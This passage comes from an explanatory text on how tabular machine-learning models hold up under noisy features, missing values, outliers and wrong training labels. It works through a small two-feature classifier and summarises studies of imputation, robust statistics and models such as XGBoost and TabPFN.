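For the Taiwanese customers, Prakash R and colleagues compared a linear model, XGBoost and a neural network. They made 100 noisy copies of each row and measured how far the predictions moved. With correlated noise of 5% in the numerical features, XGBoost's predictions moved 23% more than the linear model's. The neural network was more stable than XGBoost at lower noise levels, but its instability grew faster and matched XGBoost's at about 5%. When they also changed the categories, the network became the least stable of the three because it relied on them more.

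XGBoost still had the highest AUC on the noisy data. On clean test data, its AUC was 0.778, compared with 0.765 for the network and 0.745 for the linear model. The researchers preferred XGBoost because it kept its lead under noise. They also traced much of its instability to one feature, the latest bill, because its predictions rose and fell in jagged steps as that feature changed.

### Training with noise

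A model can learn to tolerate noise if its training data contain some. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained why. Suppose that a model's output differs from the target by r, and that the output changes by g when a feature rises by one unit. A small error ξ in the feature changes the difference to r + gξ, and its square is

r² + 2rgξ + g²ξ².

Over many random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation η, the middle term averages to zero and the last to g²η². With several features, the same reasoning gives

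error with noise ≈ error without noise + η² × average sum of squared slopes.

Training minimizes the left side, so it also pushes the slopes on the right toward zero. This flattens the fitted function, so a given error in the inputs changes its output less. Deliberately adding such a penalty on the slopes is called Tikhonov regularization.

The full calculation has another term, which depends on the remaining error r and the curvature of the function. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) says that earlier analyses overlooked a term of this kind. Bishop included such a term in his derivation and showed that it vanishes at the minimum if the noise is small, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. The equivalence is approximate when those conditions don't hold.

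Training with noise has both a benefit and a drawback for the small classifier. A linear model trained on unlimited examples with noise of s = 2 in x₁ learns the best rule for that noise, which multiplies x₁ by 1/5.

| Noise in the test data | Original rule | Rule trained with noise in x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| x₁, s = 1 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| x₁, s = 2 | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| x₂, s = 2 | 79.3% | 70.4% |

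As noise in x₁ rises from zero to s = 2, the new rule's accuracy falls by only 1.7 points, while the original's falls by 12.8. Part of this difference arises because the new rule starts 4.1 points lower on clean data, and it is more accurate than the original only when s exceeds 1. If the noise is in x₂ instead, the new rule does much worse, because it has learned to rely on that instrument.

Experiments with image classifiers, covered in a later section, mostly show the same pattern. In *Training Image Derivatives* (2023), larger networks adapted to the exact amount of noise in training and made more errors on clean images and at other noise levels. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that noise modeled on brightness changes protected best against brightness changes, while most other kinds gave little or no protection. But *A simple way to make neural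 networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that training with normally distributed noise also helped against blur and bad weather, contrary to several earlier studies. Training with one kind of noise can therefore help against other kinds, but researchers have to test the model on the noise expected in use.

### Easy and hard cases

A robustness curve averages over cases that fail at very different severities. In the small classifier, a case is hard if its sum, x₁ + x₂, is close to zero. Noise in x₁ reverses the prediction when the error has the opposite sign to the sum and is larger in magnitude, which happens with probability Φ(−|x₁ + x₂|/s). This probability reaches 10% at s = 0.7 for a patient with a sum of 0.9, but only at s = 3.1 for a patient with a sum of 4.

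Some reversals raise accuracy. At s = 0.5 the noise reverses about 4.3% of the predictions, 2.8% from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. A curve that counts every changed prediction as damage would overstate this loss more than threefold.

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues studied this on real data. They tested 18 kinds of model on three datasets, with images of letters, handwritten digits and sensor readings from a robot. To rate the difficulty of each case, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every test taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b, and in its simplest form the chance of a correct answer is

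1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here the cases served as the questions, and up to 2,000 earlier model runs per dataset served as the test takers. A case is difficult if only the most able models get it right. The researchers then added noise of 0.2 feature standard deviations to a growing share of the cases at each level of difficulty.

They compared each model's predictions before and after the noise with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

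κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if no prediction changes and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. By design, it does not use the correct labels, because noise may change a case's true class.

The hardest cases were usually the most sensitive, probably because they lie near the boundary between classes. But on the digits, three methods based on rules or trees changed their answers more often on easy cases than on medium ones. For one of them, the easiest group contained 479 images of the digit 6, and the model recognized only 256 of them after noise was added. This is a real failure, but kappa can exaggerate such failures when a group contains mostly one class. If a model assigns every case in a group to the same class before noise is added, a single changed prediction brings kappa to 0, even if 99% of the answers stay the same.

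*Noise Tolerance and Robustness Ranking in Machine Learning Models* (Padró-Ferragut, Ramírez-Quintana and Martínez-Plumed, 2025) also uses kappa to estimate how much noise a model can tolerate before its performance drops significantly. This tolerance depends on the mix of cases. The small classifier will reach any given limit on changed predictions at a lower noise level if most of a hospital's patients are borderline cases than if most are clear-cut.

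## What happens when values are missing?

The small classifier can compute with a noisy measurement but not with a blank, so a program must first fill in any missing values, a step called imputation. The choice of imputation method can affect accuracy more than the gaps themselves.

Suppose a laboratory loses the x₁ samples of half the patients in the test set. The simplest remedy is to fill in the mean of x₁ from the training data, which is 0. For these patients the classifier then predicts the sign of x₂ alone, and it is right for Φ(1), or 84.1%, of them. It is still right for 92.1% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 88.1%. No rule can avoid this loss of 4.0 points, because x₂ is the only information left about the affected patients and the classifier already makes the best use of it.

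Some databases store a blank as a code such as −999. If the classifier reads the code as a measurement, the sum is far below zero for every affected patient, and the classifier calls them all healthy. It is right for only half of them, so overall accuracy drops to 71.1%. The extra 17 points are avoidable loss. If a share p of the rows has a blank, then

accuracy with the mean filled in = (92.1 − 8.0p)%,

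accuracy with the code = (92.1 − 42.1p)%.

Both curves are straight lines. The second is about five times as steep, even though the model is the same and the same values are missing. A robustness curve for missing values therefore depends on both the model and the imputation method.

It can be hard to notice when software fills in missing values. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026) compares models on hospital records in which 78% to 94% of the cells are missing. XGBoost and TabPFN accept blanks directly. Two other models for tables, TabICLv2 and TabFM, seem to accept them too, but their software replaces each blank with the column's mean, so the model has no record of which values were missing. For these two, the researchers filled in the means themselves and added a column for each feature, with 1 where the value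 was missing and 0 elsewhere.

Missing values can also be easy to overlook when they are stored as codes. The health database UK Biobank stores "Do not know" and "Prefer not to answer" as ordinary values. For a dementia risk score, *ITU-DESC* (2026) changed these to blanks so that the model wouldn't treat them as real answers.

### Cells and rows

A severity of 10% can mean that 10% of cells are missing or that 10% of rows have missing values. If each of ten features is missing in 10% of the rows, independently of the others, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the rows are complete. Deleting incomplete rows then removes 65% of the rows. If each feature is missing in 50% of the rows, only about one row in a thousand is complete.

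Accuracy also depends on how the missing values are distributed among patients. If the small classifier's test data lack 10% of all cells at random, 18% of patients lack one measurement and 1% lack both. With means filled in, accuracy is 90.3%. If instead one group, making up 10% of patients, lacks both measurements, the same share of cells is missing, but accuracy is 87.9%.

### Three reasons for gaps

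The statistician Donald Rubin proposed the standard classification of missing data in 1976. Let X be the complete data, X_obs the observed part, and R the pattern of gaps. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) defines the three mechanisms as follows. The examples here come from the laboratory.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the gaps don't depend on the data, so P(R | X) = P(R). For example, a technician drops some of the x₁ samples.
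- Missing at random (MAR): the gaps depend only on observed data, so P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). For example, a clinic measures x₁ only in patients whose x₂ is close to zero, because a clear result makes the other test unnecessary.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): the gaps depend on unobserved data, such as the hidden value itself. For example, an instrument fails to record x₁ whenever it is above 0.

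The mechanism affects accuracy even if the number of gaps stays the same. In each row of this table, x₁ is blank for half of the patients:

| Reason for the blank | Classifier with 0 filled in | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by accident (MCAR) | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Not measured unless x₂ is between −1.05 and 1.05 (MAR) | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Not recorded above 0 (MNAR) | 88.1% | 91.2% |

The clinic loses only 0.4 points because it skips x₁ when x₂ makes the diagnosis nearly certain. With the faulty instrument, a blank is evidence of illness because it occurs in 84% of ill patients and 16% of healthy ones. The best rule therefore calls a patient with a blank ill unless x₂ is below −0.83.

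Mean imputation does much worse if the mean comes from data with the same fault. The recorded values of x₁ are then all negative and average −1.17, while the hidden ones average +1.17. Filling in −1.17 lowers accuracy to 72.1%, but filling in +1.17 gives 90.9%. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) has a similar result for a linear relationship with one feature. Filling in the mean is optimal under MCAR, but if the largest values are missing, the best value to fill in is the average of the hidden values, which cannot be calculated from the recorded values alone.

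MNAR covers many patterns. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) benchmarks imputation on 11 patterns of missing values, nine of them MNAR. One missing value can also cause another. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who skips a question about smoking and so has no value for cigarettes per day either. Gaps in real tables such as census records tend to be systematic, and the most harmful patterns do more damage than random deletion, as a later section explains.

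### Why accuracy can rise

A robustness curve can rise if the gaps carry information about the answer. Suppose that x₁ is blank for half of the ill patients and for none of the healthy ones, perhaps because some patients are too ill for the test. A model retrained on such data with a "was missing" flag can learn that a blank means illness. It is then right for every patient with a blank, who make up 25% of the total. If it treats the others as before, its accuracy is

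0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 92.1% = 94.1%.

This is 2 points above the clean baseline. The best rule does slightly better, at 94.5%, because it also raises the threshold for the remaining patients, among whom illness is now less common. If x₁ were blank for every ill patient, the model would make no errors.

The gain disappears if blanks are no longer linked to illness. Suppose a second hospital uses the model but accidentally loses the x₁ samples of half of all its patients. The model classifies every patient with a blank as ill, and its accuracy falls to 71.1%, the same as the classifier that treated −999 as a number. Test data from the first hospital would not show this drop.

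Boosted trees that handle blanks directly can score higher by learning from which values are missing, but that pattern may differ between a research database and a clinic. The researchers who developed the dementia score therefore filled in the gaps for their main analysis. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) also warns of feedback loops. For instance, if a model's predictions influence which tests doctors order, they change what a blank means.

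### Does better imputation improve predictions?

A more accurate estimate of a missing value doesn't always improve predictions. In the small classifier, x₂ contains some information about x₁, since illness raises both. The best estimate of a missing x₁ is tanh(x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Filling in this estimate instead of the mean cuts the mean squared error of the imputed values from 2 to 1.45. But tanh(x₂) has the same sign as x₂, so their sum does too, and every prediction stays the same.

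Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that filling gaps by almost any smooth rule, such as inserting a constant, can lead to predictions as good as any that the incomplete data allow. The guarantee requires training a sufficiently flexible model on the completed data, and it applies as the number of examples grows without limit. It holds for MCAR, MAR and MNAR. An earlier proof in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) covered only constants filled in under MAR, with gaps in a single feature.

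The proof relies on the model being able to distinguish imputed rows from the others. Filling in 0 puts every patient whose x₁ is missing on the line x₁ = 0. Real measurements almost never equal exactly 0, so a flexible model can apply one rule on the line and another everywhere else.

With limited data, such a rule can be hard to learn because it may jump at the imputed values. Suppose that the quantity to predict is x₁², and that x₁ is missing with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The average of x₁² is then 2, so the model should predict 2 for an imputed 0 but almost 0 for a real measurement of 0.01. Le Morvan and colleagues showed that such jumps generally remain even if every gap contains the best possible estimate. If f is the correct function for complete data, then

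best prediction − f(imputed value) ≈ ½ × curvature of f × variance of the missing value.

In the example, the difference is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. It is zero for a linear function, which has no curvature. Missing values are also hard to handle because ten features can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and each may need its own rule.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much imputation matters in practice. They deleted 20% or 50% of the cells at random from 19 datasets and combined four imputation methods with XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. They scored both the imputed values and the predictions by R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

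When imputation became more accurate, prediction accuracy typically rose by a tenth as much or less. With half of the cells missing, the best method's imputation R² was 0.3 higher than that of mean imputation, but this would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by only about 0.0075. The benefit was smaller still under MNAR, when larger values were more likely to be missing. Without flags marking the missing cells, more accurate imputation even made the predictions of XGBoost and one of the neural networks slightly worse on average. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that mean imputation works well here because a model can recognize the mean as a sign that a value is missing.

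Flags generally improved predictions even under MCAR, where they contain no information about the answer. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the flags within each row, so that they still showed how many values were missing but not which ones. The shuffled flags made the neural networks perform worse and left XGBoost's performance unchanged, so the benefit must come from knowing which values are missing. A flag may act as a switch that makes the jumps easier to learn.

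These are averages over 19 very different datasets, and XGBoost with flags and the most elaborate imputation method came first on only 4 of them. All the tasks involved predicting a number from numerical features.

### Boosted trees and foundation models

XGBoost doesn't need imputation because it learns which branch rows with missing values should follow at each split in a tree. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, which learns from many artificial datasets and can then predict on a new table without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks with small and medium-sized tables.

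Boosted trees did better in a January 2026 comparison by Liang and colleagues, which covered 43 datasets with missing values and 50 combinations of model and imputation method. On the 33 datasets with up to 10% missing, CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, had an average AUC of 0.864 without imputation, and TabPFN had 0.855. The best imputation method added only 0.002 to CatBoost's score and made the process take four times as long. On the ten datasets with more than 10% missing, XGBoost scored 0.805 without imputation and 0.811 with the best method, while TabPFN scored 0.799 without imputation. The researchers' own foundation model, designed for missing data, had the highest score in both groups, with 0.869 and 0.817.

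The two groups contain different datasets, so they don't form a robustness curve. The lower scores in the second group may reflect harder tasks as well as more missing values. The comparison also predates TabPFN-3.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, measured actual curves. They trained models on complete data, then removed whole columns from the test data and filled in each column's training mean (or most common category). This imitates sensors that stop working after a model goes into use. For each number of columns they averaged over as many as 10,000 random selections. The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost, averaged over four datasets with two classes:

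| Columns removed | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | TabPFN (2023 version) | Simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 21.8 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 26.1 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 32.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 35.3 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 27.1 |

XGBoost and LightGBM, a third boosted-tree method, lost about three times as much accuracy as the simple neural network when 20% or 40% of the columns were removed. These curves describe XGBoost with mean imputation rather than its built-in handling of missing values, and none of the models was trained on data with missing values. We can learn little about robustness from the last row, because with every column removed, all test rows are identical and each model gives them all the same answer. The loss then depends on the model's original accuracy and which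 class it predicts.

### When the gaps change after training

The pattern of missing values can differ between training and use, as it did when the model with the flag moved to another hospital. Arif Khan and colleagues built a test suite called Shades-of-Null to study this. They used seven datasets about people, of 952 to 302,640 rows, on subjects such as hiring, lending and health. They ran 29,736 experiments, combining 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model.

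In three of the ten scenarios, the training and test data had the same mechanism. In six, the mechanisms differed, for example MCAR in training and MNAR in the test. The last scenario mixed all three mechanisms in both sets. The researchers deleted answers that people might plausibly withhold, such as those about family history, exercise, medication and sleep in a diabetes dataset. Under MNAR, for instance, family history was missing for 25% of people with diabetic relatives and 5% of the rest.

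When both sets had the same mechanism and 30% of the rows had gaps, no imputation method was best in every case. Deleting incomplete rows was the worst choice overall, and on the diabetes data it lowered F1 by as much as 0.1 under MNAR. Filling in medians and most common categories was often competitive with far slower methods. On the largest dataset it took about one second, while the slowest method took 29 hours. Two methods designed for MNAR had no advantage even under MNAR. As in the experiments of Le Morvan and Varoquaux, the accuracy of the imputed values didn't reliably predict the accuracy of the model.

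To study changes in the pattern, the researchers varied the share of gaps in the training data from 10% to 50% while keeping the test data at 30%, and then did the reverse. For a random forest on the diabetes data, they found:

- Gaps in the test data lowered F1 more than gaps in the training data did. Most imputation methods lost only about 5% of F1 even with 50% missing in training, while deletion lost 10%.
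- The decline was steepest under MNAR.
- MissForest, which uses random forests to estimate each missing value from the other features, kept F1 nearly constant when the share of gaps or the mechanism changed.

Fairness was less predictable. The researchers compared the share of positive cases that the model found in different groups, such as men and women. When the training and test sets had the same missingness mechanism, imputation mostly preserved the disparity of a model trained on clean data. When the mechanism differed, the disparity rose or fell with no consistent trend. With MissForest and MCAR training data, the disparity grew when the two sets had different shares of missing values, but with MAR training data it grew when the shares were equal. F1 can therefore stay flat even when the distribution of errors between groups changes.

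MissForest did less well in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026). When the share of missing values differed between training and test data, models using MissForest kept an average of 69% of their complete-data accuracy, compared with 70% for mean imputation. The 69% average covers 36 datasets, whereas the Shades-of-Null result comes from one dataset with 952 rows, so the robustness MissForest showed in Shades-of-Null may not be typical.

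Salvador and colleagues also tested a method that trains the imputation and the classifier together, so that it fills gaps with values that help the classification even if they aren't the most accurate. They compared it with whichever standard imputation method scored highest on the test data:

| Missing in training | Missing in test | Average difference in accuracy | Share of cases in which joint training won |
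|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

When the amount of missing data changed, joint training helped only if the test data had far more gaps than the training data. When the mechanism changed, it gained 17.8 points from MCAR to MNAR but lost 2.5 points from MAR to MCAR. With no change in the pattern, it kept 89.3% of the complete-data accuracy on 98 datasets, almost the same as the 89.0% for mean imputation. The large gains are relative to methods that fill in every gap, and the comparison doesn't include boosted trees that accept blanks directly.

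## How much damage do outliers do?

An outlier is a value far outside the usual range. Unlike a blank cell, which a program can easily find, an outlier is a number like any other, so a classifier uses it in its calculation. The damage depends on both the share of values that are outliers and the size of those outliers. Accuracy therefore forms a surface over these two variables, and a robustness curve for outliers is one slice through it. The description of the curve has to state which variable the researcher held fixed, and at what level.

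### Share and size

Suppose that a fault replaces x₁ with +M or −M, with equal probability, in a share p of the test rows. For an ill patient, the sum x₁ + x₂ is then positive with probability Φ(1 + M) if the sign is plus and Φ(1 − M) if it is minus. The accuracy of the small classifier is

A(p, M) = (1 − p) × Φ(√2) + p × ½[Φ(1 + M) + Φ(1 − M)].

| Share of rows affected | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 10 |
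|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 86.7% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 79.5% |

Accuracy falls linearly as the share of affected patients grows, if the outlier size M is fixed. If the share is fixed, accuracy falls as M grows until it levels off at around M = 3. By then the false reading outweighs x₂ in almost every affected patient, so the classifier is right for only half of them, and raising M further can't lower accuracy. A test that raised M from 100 to 10,000 would show no change in accuracy, whatever the share.

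The sign of the outliers matters too. If the fault instead multiplies x₁ by a huge positive number, the reading keeps its sign, which gives the correct class for 84.1% of patients. With 10% of rows affected, accuracy is 91.3% rather than 87.9%.

### Clipping and detection

Clipping, a common defense, replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. When 10% of rows contain huge values, clipping x₁ at ±3 raises accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.0%, because a reading of 3 still outweighs x₂. A limit of ±1 gives 89.8%, but it distorts many genuine readings and lowers accuracy on clean data to 91.6%.

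Detecting outliers works better. If a program treats every x₁ beyond ±4 as missing and fills in the mean of 0, accuracy rises to 91.3%, recovering 3.4 of the points lost to outliers. The remaining loss of 0.8 points is unavoidable, since the true readings are gone.

With this filter, accuracy no longer falls steadily as outliers grow. It drops to 87.9% as M approaches 4, then jumps to 91.3% once the values cross the limit. The most harmful outliers are those just inside the limit, and a test that used only very large values would miss them.

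A program that sets its limit from the mean and standard deviation of the damaged column can fail completely, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. If a share p of a column has the same huge value, those cells lie

√((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the mean, however huge the value is. This comes to 7 for a share of 2% and 3 for a share of 10%. A rule that removes everything more than 3 standard deviations away would therefore catch none of them at 10%. Limits based on the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) avoid this problem as long as fewer than a quarter of the values are outliers.

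### Outliers in the training data

A few outliers in the training data can spoil the predictions for every row, while an outlier in the test data affects only the prediction for its own row. For example, a classifier might use only x₁ and put its cut-off halfway between the two class means, which it estimates from the training data. With clean data, the means are +1 and −1, so the cut-off is 0 and accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%.

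Suppose that a data entry error changes 5% of the ill patients' training readings to 41. Their estimated mean becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 41 = 3, and the cut-off moves to 1. The classifier then identifies 97.7% of healthy patients correctly but only half of the ill ones, so its accuracy on clean test data drops to 73.9%. If it used medians instead of means, the cut-off would move only to 0.03.

| Share of ill patients' readings changed to 41 | Cut-off from means | Accuracy | Cut-off from medians | Accuracy |
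|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 83.7% | 0.01 | 84.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 73.9% | 0.03 | 84.1% |
| 10% | 2 | 57.9% | 0.07 | 84.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 50.1% | 0.16 | 83.8% |
| 40% | 8 | 50.0% | 0.48 | 81.4% |
| 49% | 9.8 | 50.0% | 1.03 | 73.3% |

An outlier can be arbitrarily large. Among 1,000 ill patients, a single reading of 6,001 raises the mean by 6 and the cut-off by 3, which lowers accuracy to 51.1%. Direction matters again, because errors on opposite sides cancel. If half of the wrong readings were 41 and the other half −39, the mean would stay at 1 on average, although it would vary more from one training set to the next. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses balanced outliers like these. The errors it adds to the target values have a mean of 0, and the share of values with errors rises from 0% to 90% while the distribution of error sizes stays fixed.

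### Breakdown point and influence function

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far off. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber developed a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines that version as k/n, where n is the number of values in the sample and k is the smallest number of them that can move the estimate without limit when changed in any way. The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, which approaches 0 in large samples, and that of the median is about one half.

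An estimate of the center that shifts along with the data, as the mean and median do, cannot have a breakdown point above one half. Davies and Gather give the example of six values: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three numbers with a large constant λ added to each. Either group could be the genuine one, and any estimate must be far from at least one of them. An estimate that uses outside knowledge can exceed this limit. If a program restricts its estimate of the average body temperature to between 30 °C and 45 °C, no amount of bad data can push it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1, though it can still be wrong by several degrees.

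The breakdown point thus shows when an estimate can fail completely, but not how much less accurate it becomes before then. With 49% of the readings changed, which is still below the median's breakdown point, the median-based classifier does slightly worse than the mean-based one does with 5% changed. Loh (2023) calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" in *Robust statistics*.

The influence function describes the effect of a small share of bad data. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimate. If T(F) is the estimate for clean data and a share ε of the data is replaced by the value x, then

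IF(x) = (change in T)/ε, as ε approaches 0.

This is the large-sample counterpart of Tukey's sensitivity curve. For the mean, it is again x minus the mean. For the median of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it is +1.25 for every x above the median and −1.25 for every x below it. The formula predicts that changing 5% of the readings to 41 will move the mean by 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the median by 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.063. The exact figures are 2 and 0.066.

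The median's protection has a price. On clean normal data, it needs about 57% more rows than the mean for the same precision.

### Which methods are exposed

Any step that adds up the sizes of values, such as standard scaling, is vulnerable to outliers. If 0.1% of the x₁ readings become 1,000, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 32, and scaling shrinks the spread of the genuine readings to about a twentieth of what it would usually be. Differences in x₁ then have almost no effect on a method that classifies a patient by the nearest patients in the training data. At test time, one huge reading has too much effect on such a method, because it dominates the patient's distance to everybody else.

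Squared loss, which many models minimize in training, also makes them sensitive to outliers. A row with an error of 40 adds as much to the total as 1,600 rows with an error of 1, so the model shifts toward the outlier. The mean minimizes squared loss, while the median minimizes the sum of absolute errors. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the median shares its breakdown point of one half with a family of estimates in which a value's pull never weakens with distance but stays below a fixed limit. This result applies to estimates of the center of a set of numbers. In regression, a single row with an extreme feature value can still tilt a line fitted by absolute errors arbitrarily far.

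Outliers affect decision trees less because each split only compares a value with a threshold. If the largest reading in a column changes from 5 to 5,000, the possible ways to split the training rows into two groups stay the same, because only the order of the values matters. Changing a reading from 0.2 to 41 does alter the order and can put the row on the wrong side of a split, but it does no more harm than changing it to 6 would. Trees that predict numbers usually minimize squared loss, so outliers in the target values can still distort their predictions.

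### Outlying cells and outlying rows

Some robust methods look for whole rows that don't belong, such as a patient from a different population, and discard or downweight them. These methods can fail when the outliers are individual cells scattered across the table, because scattered outliers can affect most rows. If 10% of the cells in a table with 20 features are outliers scattered at random, only 12% of the rows contain none, and these methods are past their breakdown point.

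Centofanti, Dağıdır and colleagues (2026), in *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis*, tested this with simulated data. They used three classes, 20 features and 200 training rows per class, and replaced 10% of the cells with values up to 10 standard deviations above the class mean. The share was fixed and the size varied. All four of the classifiers they compared estimate a center and the correlations between features for each class:

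| Method | Outlying cells in training only | Outlying cells in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Robust to outlying rows | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Robust to outlying cells in training | Holds up | Accuracy falls |
| Robust to outlying cells in training and prediction | Holds up | Holds up |

Robust training alone was therefore not enough. The third method had learned good estimates of the classes, but it still treated the outlying test cells as if they were correct.

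The fourth method, developed by the researchers, predicts each cell from the other cells in its row and flags the cell if its value falls outside a 99% tolerance interval. This can catch values that look ordinary by themselves, such as a child's weight that doesn't fit the child's age and height. The flagged cells no longer count as normal measurements, much like the missing x₁ in the small classifier. Almost any row can fit any class if the method flags enough cells, so it penalizes a class for each cell it must flag to make the row fit, with a larger penalty for values further from the class center.

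In real data on 804 sweets sold in Switzerland, this method classified 83.2% of the sweets correctly from nine nutritional values, compared with 56.9% for the classical method. The method designed for outlying rows reached 80.5%, so the advantage of working with individual cells was much smaller than in the simulations. Nobody knows how many of the values in this table are errors.

### The TabPFN experiment

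*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) reports the best-known outlier test of a tabular foundation model. It compares TabPFN with CatBoost, a simple neural network and a linear model, all with default settings, on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets. Each dataset has up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Each cell had a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random number between 0 and an "outlier factor" of 100 or 10,000. TabPFN was very robust to these outliers, but the neural network was not.

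The 2% refers to cells, so in a table with 35 features, more than half of the rows contain at least one altered cell. But multiplication is a mild form of damage in some respects, because zeros stay zero and every number keeps its sign. If the same procedure altered only the small classifier's test data, accuracy would fall by 0.3 points, to 91.8%, even with a factor of 10,000.

The scores are also hard to translate into lost accuracy. For each dataset, the researchers set the best result to 1 and the worst to 0, using one scale for all versions of the data in an experiment. Suppose the best and worst AUCs are 0.90 and 0.80. If outliers lower a model's AUC from 0.89 to 0.87, its score falls from 0.90 to 0.70. But if another model's AUC drops to 0.50, that becomes the worst result, and the first model's score falls only from 0.975 to 0.925, so one fragile model can make the others look steadier.

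Part of TabPFN's robustness may come from how it prepares the data. It averages several predictions made from differently processed copies of the data. Some copies omit values more than 12 standard deviations from the mean, and others replace values with their quantiles, which limits the effect of a value's size. The 12-deviation rule would catch only some of the test's outliers, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. *TabPFN-3* describes a newer combination of steps that includes robust scaling and soft clipping, which compresses extreme values gradually.

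The *Nature* paper reports three other robustness tests. TabPFN still performed well when the researchers added uninformative features, made by shuffling the values of existing ones. Removing features or training rows worsened every method's performance, but TabPFN did as well with half the rows as CatBoost, the next best method, did with all of them.

### Later results

Later studies give mixed results. In *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of models that predict software defects, outliers had only a minor overall effect compared with other faults, though the effect depended strongly on the model and the data. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) reports higher F1 scores for most models trained with outliers, a result discussed in a later section. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) lists outliers among the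 common faults of real tables but does not test their effect on TabPFN. It varies irrelevant features, correlated features, the number of rows and label noise instead.

Whole rows of outliers did serious damage in *VIP-COP* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the training rows given to a tabular foundation model. The task was to detect anomalies using examples that were all supposed to be normal. For 83 datasets, the researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a pool of 6,000 rows with real anomalies, then selected 3,000 rows. Performance fell toward chance as the share of anomalies grew when rows were selected at random, but it largely held up with the new method, which won on every dataset at every share.

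Removing outliers explains only part of that advantage. At the 20% level, the method excluded 59% of the planted anomalies but also about half of the normal rows, so roughly 16% of the selected rows were still anomalies. The method probably also chose more useful normal rows. These anomalies did harm by passing as normal examples, so they are more like wrong labels than faulty measurements.

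## What happens when training labels are wrong?

As the share of wrong training labels grows, a model's accuracy often stays almost flat over a long stretch and then drops steeply. It stays almost flat at first because random errors largely cancel out, so the model can learn the right rule as long as most of the labels are correct.

Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability r, whatever the patient's condition. Let η be the true share of ill patients among those with a given pair of measurements. The share that the records list as ill is then

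recorded share = η(1 − r) + (1 − η)r = (1 − 2r)η + r.

If the label error rate r is below 50%, the recorded share equals one half when η does and exceeds one half when η does, so the best cut-off stays the same. With unlimited data, a flexible model would keep its 92.1% accuracy even if 49% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, the labels contain no information and accuracy drops to chance. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) proved in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that the cut-off also stays the same if the error rate varies from patient to patient, as long as it remains below one half and doesn't depend on the true class.

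With limited data, the curve bends earlier. Take the patient with measurements of 1.3 and −0.4. Among such patients, 85.8% are ill. Suppose that a model predicts by majority vote among the labels of 25 similar patients in the training data:

| Wrong labels | Recorded share ill | Chance that the vote is for "ill" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.8% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 71.5% | 99% |
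| 30% | 64.3% | 93% |
| 40% | 57.2% | 77% |
| 45% | 53.6% | 64% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% |

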